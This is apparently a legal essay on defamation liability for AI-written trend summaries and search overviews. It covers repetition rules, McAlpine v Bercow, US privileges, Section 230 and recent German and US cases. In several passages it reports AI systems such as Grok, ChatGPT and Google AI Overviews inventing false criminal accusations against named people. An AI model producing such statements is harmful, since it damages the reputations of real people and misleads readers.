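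AP applies its checking rules to news alerts and headlines because these may be all that the audience sees, and many people will likewise read only the summary. AP compares a politician's tweets and live remarks to press releases, which its staff must check and add to before publishing, and it warns staff against becoming "mere stenographers". A summariser chooses a few claims out of thousands and writes new sentences about them. This weakens the platform's argument, which amounts to a claim that a summariser should be a stenographer, who records everything in order.

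A dispute between the BBC and Apple shows how little of this process readers can see. In December 2024, Apple's software for shortening phone notifications produced a false headline under the BBC's name, stating that the man charged with murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. People who saw the notification had good reason to think the BBC had reported this. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the feature for news apps the next month.

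The cost of checking is a better objection, but most trends don't involve accusations, so most summaries wouldn't need this check. If a platform produced 200 summaries a day containing a harmful allegation and a person spent half an hour on each, the work would take 100 hours, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. Half an hour is too short to give the accused person a proper chance to reply, but it is often long enough to see that they need one and hold the claim back. A platform that won't pay for these checkers can still summarise trends that don't involve accusations, such as football results and film trailers.

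A summariser doesn't need to take on every duty in a newsroom's code. A platform can summarise reactions to a new phone without finding a second source or calling the manufacturer. But it should carry out the checks that protect a named person from a false accusation, because that person gains nothing from the summary's speed and suffers most of the harm when it is wrong. If the platform can't carry out those checks, it should leave the accusation out, as Wikipedia's editors do, whether or not the summary counts as journalism.

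## When repeating an accusation makes the repeater liable

Newsroom codes are voluntary, but someone whom a trend summary falsely accuses can sue the platform. American and English courts generally reject the defence of having only reported what others said. The law often treats someone who repeats another person's statement to new readers, which is called republication, as having made the statement. There are exceptions, which courts developed mostly for newspapers, booksellers and people gossiping with friends. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law of this kind can deal with AI without new statutes. If that is right, judges will start from these old cases, and anyone designing a summariser should too.

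### Tale bearers and tale makers

Section 578 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces, makes a person who repeats a defamatory statement liable "as if he had originally published it". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* gives an example in which Don writes that Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery. Don's sentence is accurate because Teresa did allege it. But if Paul is innocent, he can often win a case against Don, because what matters is whether Paul committed the robbery.

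Without this rule, anyone could safely spread a lie by attributing it to someone else. The repeater may also have a much larger audience than the original accuser. A false post from an account with 40 followers may do little harm until a summary shows it to a million people.

Expressing doubt about an accusation doesn't necessarily protect a publisher that repeats it. In *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.* (1985), a Rhode Island newspaper had reported a rumour that a local developer was behind a series of fires. It added that some residents "stretch available facts" when they connect him with the fires, and that local fire officials blamed children. The court held that the report could still be defamatory.

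A summariser should therefore check an attributed accusation as thoroughly as a direct one. It can do this by deleting the attribution from the draft and checking whether the rest is fit to publish. For example, "Users say the shopkeeper stole from a charity" becomes "The shopkeeper stole from a charity". Publishing that requires evidence of a theft, and even four thousand posts are evidence only that people are talking about one.

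Applying this test mechanically would suppress some useful summaries. If a false rumour leads people to break a shopkeeper's windows, a summary may need to mention the rumour to explain the attack and clear the shopkeeper. Courts read a text as a whole, so "Police say the shopkeeper stole nothing" should be safe if the rest of the summary is consistent with it. The Rhode Island newspaper, by contrast, had only cast doubt on the rumour it repeated. A summary should call a rumour false only when there is evidence that it is, and should do so in the same sentence that mentions the rumour.

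The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements and is now revising this one. Its members approved the first draft chapter on 20 May 2026, according to the Institute's *Daily Update* (2026). The Institute's *Torts* page lists 14 sections, which cover subjects including publication, distributors and fault, but not the privileges that protect some reports. Lawyers can already cite the draft as the Institute's position, although no Restatement binds a court until that court adopts it.

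England has a similar repetition rule, which applies to a defendant who repeats an allegation "even if he attempts to distance himself" from it (Tugendhat, 2013, in *McAlpine v. Bercow*). English courts also distinguish three levels of accusation: that someone committed a crime, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, or only that there are grounds to investigate. In 1963 the House of Lords held that newspaper reports of a police inquiry into a company could not mean that the company was guilty of fraud. So "Police are investigating the shopkeeper" is a less serious accusation than "Customers say the shopkeeper stole", provided that the police really are investigating.

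### "Why is Lord McAlpine trending?"

The English decision most relevant to trend summaries concerned a tweet about a trend. The tweet followed a *Newsnight* broadcast on 2 November 2012 that falsely accused an unnamed Conservative politician of child abuse. Newspapers repeated the allegation over the next two days, while Twitter users guessed at the name.

The politician was Lord McAlpine, a former treasurer and deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, and he was innocent. He had left his job at the party's headquarters in 1990 and had lived quietly in Italy since 2002. On Sunday 4 November his name was trending on Twitter.

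Sally Bercow, a television personality married to the Speaker of the House of Commons, had more than 56,000 followers. She tweeted "Why is Lord McAlpine trending?" and added "Innocent face" between asterisks, like a stage direction. McAlpine sued. Bercow accepted that he was innocent and did not raise a defence of truth or public interest, so the High Court had to decide only what the tweet meant.

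Her lawyer argued that the tweet only asked a question. She had noticed a name on the trending list and wanted somebody to explain it, so her tweet was as neutral as the list. He said that people trend for all sorts of reasons, and that few of her followers would remember a politician who had retired two decades earlier. The press had described the alleged abuser so vaguely that several people fitted the description, and some reports had included a denial. If readers could take such a question as an accusation of child abuse, he said, it would be almost impossible to tweet about anything. At worst, the tweet meant there were grounds for suspicion or investigation.

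McAlpine's lawyer replied that the "innocent face" was ironic. People sometimes ask a question because they want others to notice the answer, and Bercow had suggested no other reason why a long-retired peer would be trending that weekend.

The judge agreed with McAlpine. A question can be defamatory if reasonable readers would draw a defamatory conclusion from it. The readers here were Bercow's followers, who probably shared her interest in politics. They would have known that *Newsnight* had accused a leading Conservative of the Thatcher years and withheld the name. Even if they did not remember McAlpine, the title "Lord" suggested a career in public life. Bercow would have had no reason to add "innocent face" if she simply wanted information. With no other explanation for the trend, readers would conclude that McAlpine fitted the description and that Bercow had supplied "the last piece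 in the jigsaw".

The remaining question was how serious an accusation the tweet made. The newspapers had reported an accuser's claim, not a police inquiry, and Bercow's tweet in effect repeated that claim and added McAlpine's name. The repetition rule therefore treated her as having made the accusation herself. The judge held that the tweet meant McAlpine was a paedophile who had sexually abused boys in care, which was false. The denials in the press could count in Bercow's favour on damages, but they did not make the accusation less serious.

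Bercow had apologised soon after posting the tweet and, Press Gazette reported, said she had not intended to libel McAlpine. Her intention did not change what the tweet meant. She accepted an earlier settlement offer and called the ruling "a warning to all social media users", according to the Law Gazette.

Bercow asked why McAlpine was trending, which is the question a trend summary is meant to answer. Twitter's list gave no reason, and the court did not have to decide whether the list was defamatory. A summariser would have given a reason. "Lord McAlpine is trending as users discuss the BBC's abuse report" would have described the posts accurately, but it would also have supplied the missing name and falsely implied, even without irony, that he was the abuser.

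A system should therefore compare each draft with what readers already know from the news. If reliable reports describe an accused person without naming them and users supply the name, the summary, headline and trend label should all leave it out. Checking each sentence by itself is not enough, because Bercow's question was harmless to someone who had not heard of the *Newsnight* report.

The judge had to decide what the tweet meant to readers on the day it appeared. If a system says early on Friday that a man is trending "for unknown reasons", the text may not accuse him of anything. By Friday night, a broadcast may have given readers a reason to suspect him, and the same text could then read as an accusation, so the system should check names again when the news changes. The ruling could also make people liable for asking in good faith, since a user who really didn't know why McAlpine was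 trending might have written almost the same tweet.

### Court cases and official reports

The fair report privilege protects people who report on court proceedings, public meetings of government bodies and official reports. As The Volokh Conspiracy explains, the report must be substantially accurate and even-handed. In many US states the privilege applies even if the reporter knows that a witness is lying, because the public needs to know what happens in its courts. English law gives similar protection to fair, accurate and prompt reports of public court hearings.

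In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered an error in a report of a court case. *Time* magazine had reported that a man won a divorce on grounds that included his wife's adultery. He had alleged adultery, but the court had not found that she committed it, so the report was false. She sued in Florida and won $100,000. *Time* argued that a publisher should be liable for errors in reports of court cases only if it knew the reports were false or was reckless. The Supreme Court rejected this argument but sent the case back because no court or jury had decided whether *Time* was at fault.

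A summariser could make the same mistake by confusing what one side alleged with what the judge decided. It can meet the conditions of this privilege more easily than those of the other privileges, but only if it reads the record or a reliable report of it. Posts about a trial are not part of it, so if a witness testifies that a cashier took money and users add that the cashier also stole from a church, the privilege covers only an accurate account of the testimony.

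The system should link each claim to the proceeding it comes from and identify whether it is an allegation, a charge, testimony or a verdict. It should also check for later developments in the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Duty to Stop Reporting Highly Incomplete Reports of Legal Proceedings* points out that an article about a conviction may be libellous if the writer knowingly omits that a court reversed it. A trend summary can easily omit the reversal, because far more people may post about the conviction than about the successful appeal.

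The law would still allow cruel summaries. Suppose a man at a custody hearing falsely testifies that his former wife drugged their child. In many states, a platform could report the testimony to millions of strangers and be protected even if it knew he was lying. That privilege doesn't make a private family's hearing worth reporting. A rule that allowed only privileged accusations would be too strict in other cases, because it would exclude a hospital's documented warning about a surgeon merely because nobody had yet gone to court.

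### Accusations that are news even if false

Sometimes it matters that a particular person made an accusation, whether or not the accusation is true. If a mayor falsely accuses a judge of taking bribes, voters have good reason to want to know about it, because it reflects on the mayor. Some American courts protect reports of such accusations under a doctrine called neutral reportage.

The leading case is *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, had questioned the good faith of scientists who defended the pesticide DDT. *The New York Times* reported the charges, and the scientists sued. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the court held that the Constitution protects "accurate and disinterested reporting" of such charges, whatever the reporter privately thinks of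 them.

According to the Digital Media Law Project, the privilege applies only if the accuser is a responsible, prominent organization or individual, the charge is serious and concerns a matter of public interest, the accused is a public figure or organization, and the report is accurate and disinterested. The judgment in *Edwards v National Audubon Society* adds that a publisher loses the privilege if it endorses the charge or deliberately distorts it to attack the person accused. The *Times* had printed the scientists' outraged replies in the same article, which the court counted in its favour.

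Most trending accusations don't qualify, because the accuser is an anonymous user rather than a responsible, prominent organisation, or the accused is a private person such as a shopkeeper. A summary that changes "users claim" to "police say" also fails, because it isn't accurate. A system might meet the conditions when a well-known official publicly accuses another, if it quotes the statement exactly and includes the reply.

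Even then, the platform couldn't rely on the neutral reportage privilege throughout the United States. In *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), a Pennsylvania newspaper had accurately reported that a councilman accused two other local officials of sexual misconduct, and had printed one official's denial. A jury found the accusations false. The state's supreme court rejected the privilege and let the officials' lawsuit continue, and the case later settled. Volokh writes that a majority of the courts to consider the privilege, though not an overwhelming majority, have rejected it because repeated falsehoods also damage reputations.

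Volokh still sees merit in the neutral reportage doctrine, because the councilman's false charges told voters something about his fitness for office, and because without such reports political insiders know about rumours that ordinary voters don't. The Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* gives the hypothetical example of a former presidential adviser who makes an outrageous accusation against the president's lawyer. It argues that good journalists would publish the accusation because its outrageousness may be what makes it newsworthy. Buell, in *Start Spreading the News*, goes further and would protect reports of charges from disreputable people and websites, since these play a large part in public debate.

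Those arguments are good when the accuser is someone whose conduct matters to the public, but much weaker when nobody can identify the account, because voters then have nobody to hold responsible for a false charge. Some courts have extended the privilege to any source that isn't anonymous. Under that rule, the privilege might cover claims by a named stranger whom Storm-1516 paid to pose as a witness, so a summariser could have a legal defence for spreading a forgery.

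A summariser should therefore focus on an accusation only when a prominent person has made it openly. It should quote the words exactly, include the response and report what the evidence shows. Where courts reject the privilege, it may have to write that a councilman "made unsupported accusations against two colleagues" and leave out what they were. Readers would still learn how the councilman behaved.

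England reached a similar result through a different doctrine, reportage. Lord Phillips, whom Tugendhat quotes, described a newspaper that had reported both sides of a political dispute "fully, fairly and disinterestedly" without adopting the allegations. Such a newspaper did not have to check whether the allegations were true, because the public interest lay in knowing that somebody had made them.

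Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 now sets out the broader public interest defence. The statement must concern a matter of public interest, and the defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. If the statement is an accurate and impartial account of a dispute to which the claimant was a party, the court must ignore any failure to check the allegation. In other cases, a failure to check may make the defendant's belief unreasonable.

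The provision on disputes could cover a row between two members of Parliament, but probably not a crowd's accusation against a shopkeeper, at least while the shopkeeper doesn't know about it. Bercow raised neither defence. The judge did not find this surprising, because it is well known that victims of real crimes sometimes misidentify the criminal.

This defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest. If nobody at the company read an AI summary before it appeared, it is hard to say who held that belief. The company might say it believed in the system's general rules, but a court may ask about the particular accusation. If a platform hopes to use this defence, a named reviewer should record, before publication, why readers need the accusation and what checks support it.

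*Flood v Times Newspapers* (2012) shows how much those checks can matter. *The Times* had reported that police were investigating whether a detective had taken bribes. The UK Supreme Court accepted the newspaper's public interest defence for the printed article because the journalists had taken reasonable steps to check the story. Lower courts had already rejected that defence for the online version, which the newspaper left unchanged after learning that investigators had found no evidence against the detective. A person or system therefore needs to follow the investigation for as long as a summary about a suspicion stays up.

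### Stories from news agencies

A small newspaper cannot send reporters to check every story it receives from a news agency. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court held that a newspaper was not liable for reprinting agency dispatches it had no reason to doubt, and many other American courts have followed it. These courts typically require that the agency was reputable, that the newspaper did not know the story was false, that nothing in the story should have warned it of an error, and that it reprinted the story without substantial changes.

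The last condition is the hardest for a trend summary to meet. Suppose an agency writes that police "questioned a 40-year-old man and released him". A model that shortens this to "police detained a man" has changed the story in a way that harms him. For an accusation, the system should keep the agency's verbs, its attribution and any mention of a release or a denial, or quote the sentence in full. It also has to read the agency's own text, because a post may credit a news organisation with a claim it never made, as happened with the false claims credited to "Fox" after Charlie Kirk's death.

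This defence can protect harmful text, because hundreds of outlets may repeat the agency's mistake without being liable. A summariser should watch for the agency's corrections, though the defence may not require it. Relying strictly on the defence could also make a summary less fair, because adding a later acquittal from a court record changes the agency's story, perhaps substantially. A careful publisher should add the acquittal anyway, and has little reason to worry about negligence if the record is clear.

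### Delivering other people's words

Liability is narrower for people who deliver a text without writing or editing it. Under section 581 of the Restatement (Second), a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the material is defamatory.

*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) applied this idea to an early online service. CompuServe carried a newsletter that another company produced, and the newsletter's competitor sued CompuServe over statements in it. The court dismissed the case because CompuServe "neither knew nor had reason to know" of the statements. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the court thought CompuServe could no more feasibly examine every publication it carried than any other distributor could. But a distributor could be liable if it did nothing after someone complained. The Cato Institute notes that this gave online services an incentive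 not to know what they carried.

The Institute's new draft changes the old rule. In The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, Robert Post, one of the two professors leading the revision, describes the old rule as "notice and takedown", because a library that received a complaint had to remove the book or be prepared to defend a lawsuit. Post also explains that nobody can "publish" a defamatory statement, in the legal sense, without actually knowing the content of what they transmit. That requirement makes sense for a librarian with a million books, but if it applied to a company whose software composes the text, it could reward the company for making sure that no employee reads it.

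X delivers users' posts, but its own software writes the summary above them, so the distributor rule fits the posts much better than the summary. An English defence for secondary publishers likewise excludes the author and editor of a statement. A US statute, Section 230, shields online services from liability for information that others provide, and it has largely replaced the distributor rule for users' posts. Whether it also covers AI text is a separate question.

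A platform should still treat a complaint as notice. If someone explains that a summary has confused them with a convicted fraudster, the platform should hide the claim in every version of the summary while a person checks it. But people can't complain in time about a summary they don't know exists. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of Google's false claims only after a concert organiser had acted on them. Automatic removal could also let a guilty politician suppress an accurate summary by complaining. If the disputed claim rests on a court judgment, the platform should quickly compare the two and restore the claim if it matches.

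People who pass on rumours in private also have some protection. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes an example from the Restatement in which a father tells his daughter about a rumour, which he doesn't believe, that her fiancé is an embezzler. The privilege can protect him because of their relationship and because he describes it as a rumour. A trend summary can also call a claim a rumour, but the platform has no such relationship with its readers.

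### Carelessness with private people

When no exception applies, an American claimant still has to show that the publisher was at fault. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court let the states choose the standard for private people, as long as they did not impose liability without fault. Most chose negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable publisher would. Volokh notes that a few states might still hold a careful publisher liable for a false statement about a purely private matter, such as adultery.

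The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander* reproduces a commentary from the Institute's draft, which explains that speakers will not be liable if they could not reasonably have foreseen a statement's meaning or falsity. In April 2024, X might have argued that nobody could have foreseen that a model would mistake missed basketball shots for vandalism. That argument would be much weaker now. The standard warning that "Grok can make mistakes" also shows that the company knows the general risk, though not that anyone knew a particular sentence was false.

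In practice, a platform must make reasonable checks before publishing and keep a record of them. For the school bus driver whom two parents accuse of smelling of alcohol, the checks would include tracing the posts, looking for a statement from the school and giving the driver a chance to respond. A platform that published after only tracing the posts would have difficulty explaining why it skipped the other two checks.

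A negligence standard can also delay a useful warning. Parents would want to know the same afternoon if a school bus driver was drunk, but checking the evidence might take a day. It is usually better to alert the school and keep the driver's identity out of the summary.

A private person doesn't become a public figure because an accusation about them is trending. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a US senator publicly mocked government funding for a scientist's research on aggression in monkeys. The senator argued that the scientist was a public figure, partly because newspapers had reported the scientist's response. The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the claimant famous. A summariser should treat people as private unless it has evidence that they had a public role before the accusation began to trend.

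### Serious doubts about public figures

Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court created this rule for officials in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to other public figures. A publisher that detests a politician still lacks actual malice if it believes what it publishes.

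*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) explains what recklessness means. In a televised speech, a political candidate in Louisiana read out a union member's answers to questions the candidate had asked him. The answers falsely implicated a deputy sheriff in criminal conduct, and the candidate had done little to check them. The deputy won $5,000 at trial, but the Supreme Court ruled for the candidate. It held that failing to investigate does not by itself prove recklessness, because the claimant must show that the publisher "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement. The union member had sworn to his answers, and the deputy had not shown that the candidate knew of any reason to distrust the union member.

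The Court also recognised that publishers may claim to have believed almost anything. It described circumstances in which that claim would probably fail, and AI summarisers make errors that closely resemble each of them.

| Reason to reject a publisher's claim of good faith | Counterpart in a trend summary |
|---|---|
| The publisher made up the story | An invented detail, such as Grok's false statement that authorities were investigating Klay Thompson |
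| The story rests entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call | One post from an account that nobody can identify |
| Only a reckless person would spread so improbable a story | The false story that New York's mayor would send police to shoot an earthquake |
| There are obvious reasons to doubt the informant | A "Fox 11 Reno" account with no connection to the Fox station |

A summariser should stop when it detects any of these, whether or not the named person is famous. The comparison is inexact because the Court was considering a human publisher's state of mind. A claimant would have to show what employees knew, or persuade a court to treat the system's internal warnings as the company's knowledge.

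Those warnings give platforms a reason to avoid estimating whether an accusation is true. If a system publishes an accusation against a governor after estimating that it has a 20% chance of being true, the record of that estimate would be strong evidence of doubt, whereas a competitor that never made an estimate would have no such record. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *St. Amant* that its test might be said to put "a premium on ignorance", but accepted this to avoid discouraging people from criticising officials. A platform should still make the estimate and have the software block publication when it is low, because recorded doubt is a legal risk mainly when the company publishes despite it.

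The actual malice rule would probably protect a platform whose summary presented the forged newscast about Sherrod Brown as true, if nobody at the platform had noticed the signs of forgery. The summary could still mislead voters a week before an election. Claims about public figures therefore need the same checks as claims about anyone else, even though the law requires less. A platform that worried only about lawsuits might make the opposite mistake and refuse to report a well-documented scandal because the politician was rich enough to sue.

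A company may learn that an accusation is false only after publishing it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty to Correct Your Own Libelous Posts*, the few American courts to consider this issue have mostly asked what the publisher knew when it first posted the text. Under that approach, a company that published the accusation innocently may avoid liability even if it knowingly leaves it online. A trend summary that the system keeps rewriting may be different, since a court could treat a substantially new version as a new publication. Each time the system revises the text, it should recheck every accusation, including those in sentences it hasn't changed.

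## How courts have treated false AI summaries

The law on repeating accusations comes mostly from cases about newspapers, and courts have only begun to apply it to software-generated text. Most of the cases so far concern search engines or chatbots, and none of those below involves a trend summary.

| Case | Product | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | Chatbot | Judgment for OpenAI on the evidence |
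| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg, September 2025 | Chatbot's public reply on X | Interim order against xAI |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich, May 2026 | Search summary | Interim order against Google |
| Perfume company v. search company, Berlin, June 2026 | Search summary | Interim order refused |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, July 2026 | Chatbots | Claim may proceed, nothing proved |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois, September 2026 | Search summary | Part of the claim may proceed, nothing proved |
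| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | Search summary | No ruling on whether Google is liable |

Only *Walters* ended with a judgment on the evidence. An interim order is a quick decision on limited evidence, and a full trial can reach a different result. In *Starbuck* and *Keene*, Google asked the judges to dismiss the claims. A judge who refuses decides only that the claimant could win if the allegations are true. MacIsaac dropped his suit and Battle's went to arbitration, so neither produced a ruling on whether an AI summary was defamatory.

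### Whose statement it is

A platform can argue that the claims in a summary belong to the people who first made them and that its software only shortened them. A Munich court considered this argument at length.

In January 2026, somebody searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It falsely said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and was connected with a business that a law firm had warned about. It then listed the supposed signs of the scam and advised readers what to do. The first source listed was the law firm's article, which didn't mention the publisher, and none of the other linked pages connected the publisher with the business.

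The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an order to stop Google from repeating the claims. The regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the request on 28 May, although *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order.

The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, mainly because it contained claims that appeared in none of its sources. Google's software had also generated the wording and headings, and only Google could influence the algorithms.

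Google relied on earlier rulings that make a search engine liable only after somebody points out an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet at all, and that a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges replied that people can search without AI Overviews, and that Google can compare an overview with the pages it cites without contacting anyone. They added that if Google won, nobody would be liable for the connection the overview had made, because the publishers could not sue the websites over something the websites had never said.

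The publishers lost on two points. They had not shown that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, and the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true. They also objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, but neither overview contained it. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would hold Google responsible for an implied claim only if it was a claim of fact that readers could hardly avoid inferring.

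Google said it would appeal, Connor reported. No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December.

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of similar software. A perfume company objected that a search engine's AI tools named its trademarks when listing cheap imitations of its perfumes. The court refused to order the search company to stop. It held that the search company did not steer the content of the summaries, that the summaries did not look like its own commercial communication, and that it had only created the technical conditions for presenting what other people had written.

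*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, argues that this approach better reflects how these tools work, since software generates each text on request from outside sources. It warns that companies might block too much if every text counted as their own. That is a fair concern, but the Berlin ruling is weak authority on defamation. In EU trademark law, a company "uses" a trademark only if the trademark appears in its own commercial communication, but a false accusation can be defamatory without advertising anything. The websites in the Berlin case also did compare the perfumes, whereas in the Munich case the harmful connection existed only in the overview.

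Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on the view that companies are responsible for such text. Besides the Munich and Hamburg rulings, he cites two under competition law, from Frankfurt and Hamm. In the Frankfurt case, plastic surgeons complained about an AI Overview on a medical procedure. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but found that this one was not false when read as a whole (PPC Land, 2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal in the Hamm case, and its decision could show lower courts which approach to follow.

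### A Grok post about Campact

The Hamburg case is the closest to a trend summary, because Grok was writing publicly on X. On 6 August 2025, the @grok account replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list falsely stated that Campact, a campaigning association, received a high share of its income from federal funds, and cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports as sources. Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

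On 23 September 2025, Campact obtained an interim order against xAI from the Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statement as its own by presenting it on an account it ran, and that using an AI to write the post made no difference. It saw no reason to think that X users discount Grok's posts. It reasoned that users would give them particular weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

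The order is only three pages long. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing, so the judges didn't have to weigh any evidence that the claim was true. The main proceedings were still open when heise online reported the order, and a fuller argument might have led to a different result.

The court accepted the case because the post was in German, appeared under a German post and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court did not rely on X being generally available in Germany. By that reasoning, a German court could hear a case against X over a German-language trend summary about a German shopkeeper, but probably not over an English one about an American athlete.

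### Applying the German rulings to posts

Suppose a trend summary falsely reports that police have arrested a shopkeeper for stealing from a charity. The posts accuse the shopkeeper of theft, but none mentions an arrest.

Most of the Munich court's reasoning applies directly. The software writes the headline and the paragraph in its own words, the platform controls the software, and users could read the posts without it. The platform can also check the summary against the posts and find that none of them mentions the arrest. The shopkeeper cannot sue the users over the arrest, because they didn't mention it. The platform's position is weaker than Google's in one respect, because Google's overview answered a search that already contained the word "scam", while a trend summary can appear without anyone asking about the shopkeeper.

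If the summary mentions only the theft, as the posts did, the Munich court's main point against Google no longer applies, because the summary adds no claims of its own. But the publishers also won on some complaints about claims that may have come from real customer reviews, such as the claim that the company ignored letters. The court held that Google had made these claims its own by rewording them. A platform that paraphrases accurately could therefore still lose in Munich. It would have a better argument before a court that followed the Berlin ruling, but that ruling concerned a trademark, and the platform would first have to persuade the court to extend it to personal reputation.

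Both winning claimants were organisations. A private person's claim should be at least as strong, since German law protects companies' reputations by extending to them a right that belongs first to people. The Munich court did not apply European data protection law because the publishers were not natural persons, which leaves open whether a shopkeeper could also rely on that law.

### Section 230 and text that adds something

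In the United States, a platform may get a case dismissed before the court considers any of this. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If an X user falsely calls a shopkeeper a thief, the shopkeeper can sue the user but not X. The protection generally continues after the shopkeeper complains, which makes it much stronger than the old rule for bookshops.

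A service loses this protection for content it helped to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. In a 2008 case about a website for finding flatmates, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked whether the service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The website had no immunity for its questions about matters such as users' sex and whether they had children, because it required users to answer them. It was immune for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

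In 2016, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google even though its search preview had wrongly linked a man to a child indecency case. The man had searched for his own name and found it right after the words "indecency with a child". A list of court decisions had printed his unrelated lawsuit after one about child indecency, and Google's preview ran the two entries together. The court reasoned that Google had only shortened and displayed somebody else's text.

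A language model given the same list might write that the man had been accused of indecency with a child. Both texts might give readers much the same false impression, but the model's sentence would not have come from another website. Eugene Volokh argues that Section 230 doesn't cover such a sentence, because the company's own program composed it. It doesn't matter that the model learned its words from other people's writing, because a human libeller also uses words that others have used before, and the damage comes from how the libeller puts them together.

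Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, saying that AI can now generate content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" what others have provided, and that such content is not protected. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230, so his remark is not binding.

His wording also suggests the best reply for a company that makes summaries. It echoes the statute, which covers, among others, services offering software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Since a summary is a digest, the company can argue that Congress expected services to condense other people's words, and that a service should not lose its protection because it uses better software to do so. Volokh's argument is strong against a chatbot that makes up a crime, but weaker against a system that accurately reports what ten posts allege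 about a shopkeeper.

I think the reply fails once the summary adds to the accusation, because nobody else provided the addition.

 

| Draft summary, when posts say only that the shopkeeper stole | What the software added | Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a user's post in full | Nothing | Strong |
| "Users accuse the shopkeeper of stealing from a charity" | New wording, same claim | Disputed |
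| "The shopkeeper stole from a charity" | Removed the attribution | Weaker |
| "Police accuse the shopkeeper of stealing" | A false official source | Weak |
| "Police have arrested the shopkeeper" | A false event | Weak |

Under this distinction, a summary that faithfully repeated the forged allegations against Sherrod Brown might have a better defence than one that got a small detail wrong, although the faithful version could do just as much harm. A platform should not skip its checks on accurate paraphrases because of Section 230.

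Companies have not relied on the Section 230 defence as often as one might expect. In *Starbuck*, Google asked for dismissal on three other grounds and assumed, for the purposes of that request, that an AI's output can be defamatory. OpenAI won *Walters* without needing Section 230. *Bouck*, a different kind of case, offers claimants some support. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that the court let claims against a platform proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The court accepted the claimants' allegations as true, and its ruling does not bind other courts and may be overturned on appeal.

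### Whether disclaimers help

OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters*, but so did the unusual circumstances. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had no part in the case. The journalist had a copy of the real complaint, soon found that the answer was wrong and never published it.

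Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the Georgia judge in Walters's case against OpenAI considered how a reasonable reader would have understood the answer and whether the journalist had believed it. OpenAI won on both points. It also used expert evidence, which Walters did not rebut, to prove which warnings ChatGPT showed and in what circumstances.

Few readers of a trend summary have a court document to compare it with, as the journalist in *Walters* did, and X's standard warning doesn't single out any claim. A platform that relied on *Walters* would have to explain why an ordinary reader should have disbelieved one particular sentence.

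The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google, that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. It compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, where a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The court found no hint in the overview that the content might be unreliable. Google promotes AI Overviews as a convenience, and the court added that they would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

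The argument about disclaimers in *Keene* is unresolved. Google argued that its overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". According to Bot Mutiny, a small news site, the federal judge could not dismiss the claim on that basis because the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared.

Judge Meghan Adams was similarly cautious in *Starbuck*, refusing to assume that readers of the statements had seen Google's warnings. She wanted to know what the warnings said, how prominent they were and whether users researching Starbuck saw them. X would face the same questions about a trend summary. If another company displayed the summary on its own website without the disclaimer, X's records of what its own users saw would be of little help.

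### Who read it

A chatbot's answer may have only one reader, which can make a defamation claim hard to prove. In *Walters*, the only reader did not believe the answer. Conservative activist Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google lists 22 statements its AI made between August and October 2025 that falsely linked him to crimes including sexual assault. Google has not argued that any of the statements were true, but it has argued that he did not identify anyone else who received them.

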